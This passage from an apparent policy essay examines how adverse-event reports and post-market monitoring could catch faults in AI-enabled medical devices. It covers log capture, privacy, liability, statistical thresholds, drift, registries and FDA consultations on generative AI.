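Automatic capture avoids much of this trade-off. Software could complete five of the 12 fields and part of a sixth. A surgeon could press a button on the navigation screen, and the system would attach the version, settings, scan number, output and log number. The surgeon would then describe the harm and what happened. As with paying for reports, though, analysts could not compare report counts from before and after the change.

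The remaining work could be split into two stages. First, the reporter would spend a few minutes describing what he or she saw, did and found. Then the maker and an independent investigator would add the replay, the expected output and a judgment about the AI's role. Mui and colleagues divide the work in much the same way.

Not every report needs the second stage. Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring more documentation for more severe incidents and starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, since overly broad criteria have drowned out useful reports in other fields. They also warn that separate reporting systems tire people out, which is a good reason to add the AI fields to the FDA's existing form instead of creating a new one. They would consider exempting developers who test enough before release from mandatory reporting, but this would be a mistake for medical AI because such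 testing can't reveal a fault introduced by a later update.

Summary reports need the same fields for each event they cover. According to Ren and colleagues, makers of 552 of the 903 AI devices were eligible to use summary reports for malfunctions.

Automatic capture may record nothing if the program crashes. The vendor also decides what the software records and has an interest in what the log shows. Hospitals should therefore keep their own copy of the log from the day of the report, as in the navigation example, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

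### Trade secrets and patient privacy

Keeping a product's workings secret is a weak reason for its maker to withhold a version number, which any customer can see on the screen, or the fact that a function was on. It is a stronger reason to withhold a vendor's hidden instructions to a language model or details of its training data. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing what competitors already know does a developer little harm, and that more sensitive details can go to the government alone. Outsiders then couldn't check the regulator's conclusions. If a maker insists on hiding the version, the regulator could publish a code that stays the same for every report on that release, so that researchers could still group the reports. They can't do this when carmakers withhold the automation version.

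Privacy is a more serious problem because the input is often the patient's own record. A head scan can be detailed enough to reconstruct a face, and a prompt to a language model may contain much of a medical chart. The form should therefore identify the input only by a reference number, while the scan or prompt stays at the hospital for investigators with permission to see it. Keeping it for a few weeks might be enough to investigate a surgical injury but not a missed cancer. Storing every input for years would increase the damage from a data breach, so hospitals could keep the inputs for diagnostic tools longer than those for tools whose errors show up immediately.

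### Fear of liability

A doctor who writes "I saw the warning and continued" has created evidence for a malpractice suit. A maker has similar worries about admitting that its model was wrong. American rules let reporters deny that a device caused the harm, and the European Commission's template for general-purpose AI models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These statements offer limited protection, because a plaintiff can use the facts in a report even if nobody admitted fault.

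Bommasani and colleagues note that even mandatory reporting systems can have low compliance, and that legal protection for reporters may help. A limited form of protection could bar courts from using the doctor's written account while leaving the original log and medical record available to the patient. The patient would lose little, since the doctor might not have written the account without that protection.

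Automatic capture may make doctors more fearful. A log could show that a radiologist accepted the AI's answer after two seconds, and some doctors will avoid a tool that records this. Hospitals could reduce the fear by promising to use the logs to discipline staff only for deliberate misconduct, but that promise wouldn't bind a court.

### False precision about the AI's role

The last field is the most likely to mislead people. Suppose the AI contributed to ten of 50 injuries, and reporters judge each case correctly 80 percent of the time. They will blame the AI for eight of those ten injuries and for eight of the other 40, so half of the 16 reports that blame it will be wrong. Adding a percentage such as "75 percent certain" would only make the guesses look like measurements.

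People are better at classifying what went wrong than at judging what caused the harm. In Ren and colleagues' study, two investigators independently sorted European safety notices by type of device problem. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80, higher than in nearly all the tests of methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. They were researchers working from written notices, so hurried clinicians might do worse. Still, the form should ask for the observable facts first and about the AI's role last.

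The form should ask whether the reporter suspects that the AI contributed to the harm, with the options "suspected", "not suspected" and "can't tell". Without this question, reporters would put their suspicions in the narrative, where an analyst could easily mistake them for findings. Only an investigator should be able to enter "contribution likely" or "contribution unlikely", with supporting evidence such as a replay or a log. The database should keep both answers and their dates, so that a later finding doesn't erase the original suspicion. Analysts could use the reporter's answer to decide which cases to investigate first, but they should not count it as evidence of cause.

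## What reports cannot show without usage data and monitoring

Even a complete report describes what happened to one patient, and some AI faults are visible only in the results of many patients. Babic and colleagues extend their example of a healthy person to whom a model gives an 80 percent chance of disease. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients that same 80 percent chance, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. If that estimate were accurate, about 80 would be ill, and the number would rarely fall below 72 by chance. The device is miscalibrated, meaning its stated risks don't match how often the disease occurs.

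Nobody could learn this from a single case. The high risk score looks correct for each of the 30 ill patients. Any one of the 70 healthy patients could be among the one in five expected to be healthy at that score, so the doctor has no malfunction to report, even if the patient had an unnecessary biopsy. Smaller errors take more patients to find. If 70 percent of patients were ill instead of 80, an analyst would need data on about 120 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

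### Drift and errors in one group

A device's performance can also decline when the device itself has not changed. The FDA invited comments from the public on this problem in 2025. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, it uses the term "drift" for changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and hospital infrastructure that can make a tool less reliable.

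Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of ill patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones. At a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so 69 percent of its flags are right. The clinic then starts screening healthier people, and only 50 of the next 1,000 are ill. The tool now raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so 32 percent are right. It still meets its specification, and each false flag is an error that the label allows for.

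Changes in medical practice can do similar damage. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might have learned that patients are usually very ill when their doctors order a lactate test. If the hospital starts running that test on everyone who arrives, the model will overestimate the risk for many people who are fine. A tool can also become less accurate when it is moved to a new place, because the patients there may be different. Babic and colleagues point out that, by some measures, the most common chronic conditions are high cholesterol and high blood pressure in New York but obesity and heart disease in California.

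An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group. For example, among 1,000 women with cancer, a mammography tool might miss the cancer in 8 percent of the 900 older women and 30 percent of the 100 younger women. It would miss 102 cancers and find about 90 percent overall, the rate stated on its label. If 2 percent of misses led to a report, the FDA would receive about two reports, far too few to show that the tool is nearly four times as likely to miss a younger woman's cancer.

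Babic and colleagues discuss a proposal to give AI devices labels, like those on food, that would describe the patients used to train and test each device. A doctor could then see that a device had been tested only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, and hesitate to use it on young Black women in California. But a label can't show whether the device's performance has declined since it was tested.

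### What usage data add

Injury reports become more useful when analysts know how often people used the device. Suppose harm occurs in 1 of 1,000 procedures and 5 percent of harms lead to a report. After 200,000 procedures:

expected reports = 200,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 10

A regulator needs a threshold that the number of reports would seldom reach by chance. If harms are independent and ten reports are expected, there is about a 5 percent chance of 16 or more. If the risk of harm doubles, the expected number rises to 20, and the chance of 16 or more rises to 84 percent. Flagging the device at 16 reports would therefore catch most doublings, but it would also raise a false alarm about one time in 20 when the risk has not changed.

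If investigators captured every harm, 10,000 procedures would do the same job:

| Procedures | Harms captured | Expected count | Flag at | False alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 | 3 | 1% | 8% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 2.5 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 200,000 | 5% | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

If surgeons use a device 20,000 times a year, they take ten years to perform 200,000 procedures with it and six months to perform 10,000. If the risk of harm doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, 200 extra people will be harmed over the ten years, but only ten over the six months.

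The threshold of 16 is only as good as the numbers behind it. If news coverage raised the share of harms reported from 5 to 10 percent, the regulator would have an 84 percent chance of a false alarm with no change in risk. If surgeons had actually done 300,000 procedures instead of 200,000, the chance of a false alarm would be 43 percent. (The TruDi reports came without any count of procedures, so nobody could have set a threshold for them.)

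Complete capture removes the uncertainty about reporting, but a real doubling could still come from harder cases or less skilled surgeons. A regulator that monitors many devices will also get false alarms. The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, and checking each one once at this threshold would produce about 70 false alarms even if every device were as safe as before. A crossed threshold should therefore start an investigation, not a recall.

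### Where the numbers could come from

No single source has both the use of the AI and the patient's outcome in a reliable form.

| Source | What it can supply | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Device logs | Number of uses, model version, output | What happened to the patient |
| Registries | Uses and results from many hospitals in one format | Hospitals that don't take part |
| Health records | Diagnoses, test results, doctors' notes | Whether the AI was on, and which version |
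| Insurance claims | Procedures and later hospital stays, even at other hospitals | Clinical detail |

Registries can find a fault that is too thinly spread for any one hospital to notice, such as two extra errors at each of 50 sites with the same brand of scanner. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which it describes as the first large-scale one for monitoring AI performance. The registry helps practices track how models perform in different settings, according to Radiology Business' *Monitoring, reimbursement and transparency*, and the college has urged the White House to support national registries of this kind. Coverage is likely to be a problem. Bizzo (2024), in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, counted 18 recognized centers in the college's wider AI quality program, although the college exchanges images and data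 with over 40,000 imaging facilities. A registry can also miss errors if it compares the AI's answer with the radiologist's report, because a bleed that both missed will count as agreement.

Health records cover far more patients, and Callahan, Fries and colleagues (2019) showed in *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* that the doctors' notes in them can add a lot of information. They searched the records of about 1.7 million adults treated at Stanford between 1995 and 2014 and found 6,583 who had received a hip replacement. They then built a program to identify the make of the implant, complications such as infection or wear, and hip pain from the notes.

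Training such a program normally requires people to label many notes by hand. The researchers instead wrote about 50 rough rules. One rule rejected complications listed under "Past Medical History", because those were probably old. A statistical model weighted the rules and used them to label up to 50,000 documents, and a neural network learned from those labels.

The program's best results across several tasks were 96.3 percent precision (the share of the items it picked out that were correct) and 98.5 percent recall (the share of the real items that it found). Complications are probably harder to recognize than implant names. More importantly, the program found over six times as many complications as the coded entries alone. The extra events showed that some implants carried a higher risk of repeat surgery than others, which the coded data did not reveal. By the calculation above, capturing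 six times as many harms would let an analyst detect a doubling with about a sixth as many procedures.

The notes may also give early warning. Patients who later needed repeat surgery averaged 4.97 mentions of hip pain beforehand, compared with 3.23 for patients with no record of repeat surgery. All of this comes from one health system, though, and doctors elsewhere may write their notes differently.

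### Why the records seldom show the AI

Hip implants suit this method because the surgeon names the implant in the operative report. The use of AI often isn't recorded this way. A tool that checks for brain bleeds may run on an image server and move suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist's report may not mention the tool, especially if it flagged nothing. The insurance claim for a head scan can look the same whether or not any software analyzed the scan. Callahan and colleagues note that even implants were hard to trace until recently, because hospitals did not record unique device identifiers.

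An analyst who doesn't know which patients the AI affected can compare harm before and after the hospital installed it, but this comparison is weaker. Suppose the tool analyzes 60 percent of scans and doubles the risk of harm for those patients. Harm across all patients then rises by a factor of only 1.6. If ten harms would be expected without the tool and the threshold is 16, the chance of catching the problem falls from 84 to 53 percent. Hospitals could avoid this by having the software write its name, version and on-off status into each patient's record. Investigators could also use those details to match an incident report to the right log.

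### The FDA's request for comment in 2025

The FDA has long accepted that tests before sale can't show how an AI device will perform later. In its September 2025 request for public comment, it noted that makers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed test sets, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a hospital change. It asked what people measure once a device is in use, whether they rely on health records, device logs or patients' own accounts, and what should trigger a closer look. The agency stressed that it was not issuing guidance or proposing a change in policy.

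It received more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarized. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association added that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. This argument is weaker than AdvaMed's, since the tool in the clinic example was locked and its flags still went from mostly right to mostly wrong because the patients changed.

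Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought makers should do it. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in "black box" models and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to try. It also asked the FDA to add AI-specific items to device reports, including one for a mismatch between the training data and the patients a hospital treats. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

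Makers are better placed to analyze a model, but they can't do it alone because they may never learn what happened to the patient. The FDA could make them responsible for the analysis while hospitals supply the outcomes, with some public money for the smallest hospitals.

The AHA also wanted the FDA to exempt decision-support software that falls outside the legal definition of a device from monitoring, for practical reasons such as that a hospital may need a tool for only six months. But the makers of this software have no duty to report injuries to the FDA, so an exemption would leave the software with neither reports nor monitoring.

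### The 2026 paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and can answer the same question in different ways. The agency had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for early feedback and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the monitoring options include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift or declining performance.

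Each option would miss some faults. Repeating a test can reveal that the model has changed, which matters when a device depends on a general-purpose model that another company updates. But if the test cases stay the same, the results won't show that the patients have changed. Clinicians who review real outputs would see cases from current patients, but they would mostly find common errors. If 1 output in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61 percent chance that a sample of 500 contains none. Drift-monitoring software can compare this month's patients with last year's without waiting for outcomes, but a different mix of patients doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

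The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterward. This could be reasonable, because no test before sale can cover every question a patient might ask a chatbot. Its safety depends heavily on how many harms the monitoring captures. If a device doubles a risk, that can determine whether ten or 200 extra people are harmed before regulators are likely to notice. The monitoring should therefore be running on the day the device goes on sale, and the FDA should be able to suspend sales if the maker stops supplying data. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm, thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. She also observes that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

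The paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Continuing an old dispute over responsibility, provider groups argued that developers should answer for the safety and performance of their devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports controls after sale that increase gradually with risk. It warns that abrupt lines between risk categories would encourage makers to design products around the lines instead of the actual risk. That concern is fair for expensive requirements such as clinician review, but a count of uses by model version is cheap enough to require for every AI device.

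The FDA has not yet issued a final policy. On October 1, 2026, it listed its priorities for the next 12 months, which include finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and drafting guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In early November, it was still planning its generative AI policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). That policy could take much longer than a year to finish. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years after that (Covington, 2026, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

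### What monitoring misses

Monitoring detects changes only in what its designers chose to measure. In a comment on the 2025 request, Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, listed harms that standard measures rarely include: extra appointments, delays in care, confusion about the AI's role, and distress when an automated result contradicts what patients know about their own bodies. A registry that counts missed tumors will not record any of these. Someone also has to decide how much decline is too much. Babic and colleagues want the FDA to recommend measures in draft guidance and ask companies for their views. That seems better than letting each maker choose measures that suit its product.

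Some outcomes, such as missed cancers, are discovered only after the version of the tool involved is no longer in use. Others may never be discovered. If only flagged patients get a second test, the hospital will learn how many flags were false but not how many ill patients the tool missed.

Successful treatment can make a good prediction look wrong. Suppose a tool warns that each of 100 hospital patients has an 80 percent risk of collapsing within a day, the staff treat them all, and only 30 collapse. The numbers match the miscalibration example, but here the tool may have been right and helped prevent about 50 collapses. An analyst would need to know what the staff did after each warning and how similar patients fared without a warning.

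Manufacturers also hold much of the data. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". A company that finds a rise in errors can report on a different period or group of patients in which the rise doesn't appear. Regulators could make this harder by setting the measures and thresholds before the data come in and by requiring companies to submit the underlying counts with their summaries.

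Because monitoring depends on these earlier choices, regulators still need reports in which people can describe anything that worries them. For example, someone complained that Sonio Detect attached the names of fetal structures to the wrong body parts. A system that measures how often the software recognizes each structure might have had no category for that error, but a person looking at the screen could describe it in one sentence. The maker could then search its stored images for the same mistake, count how often it occurs in each version of the software, and add it to the errors it monitors.
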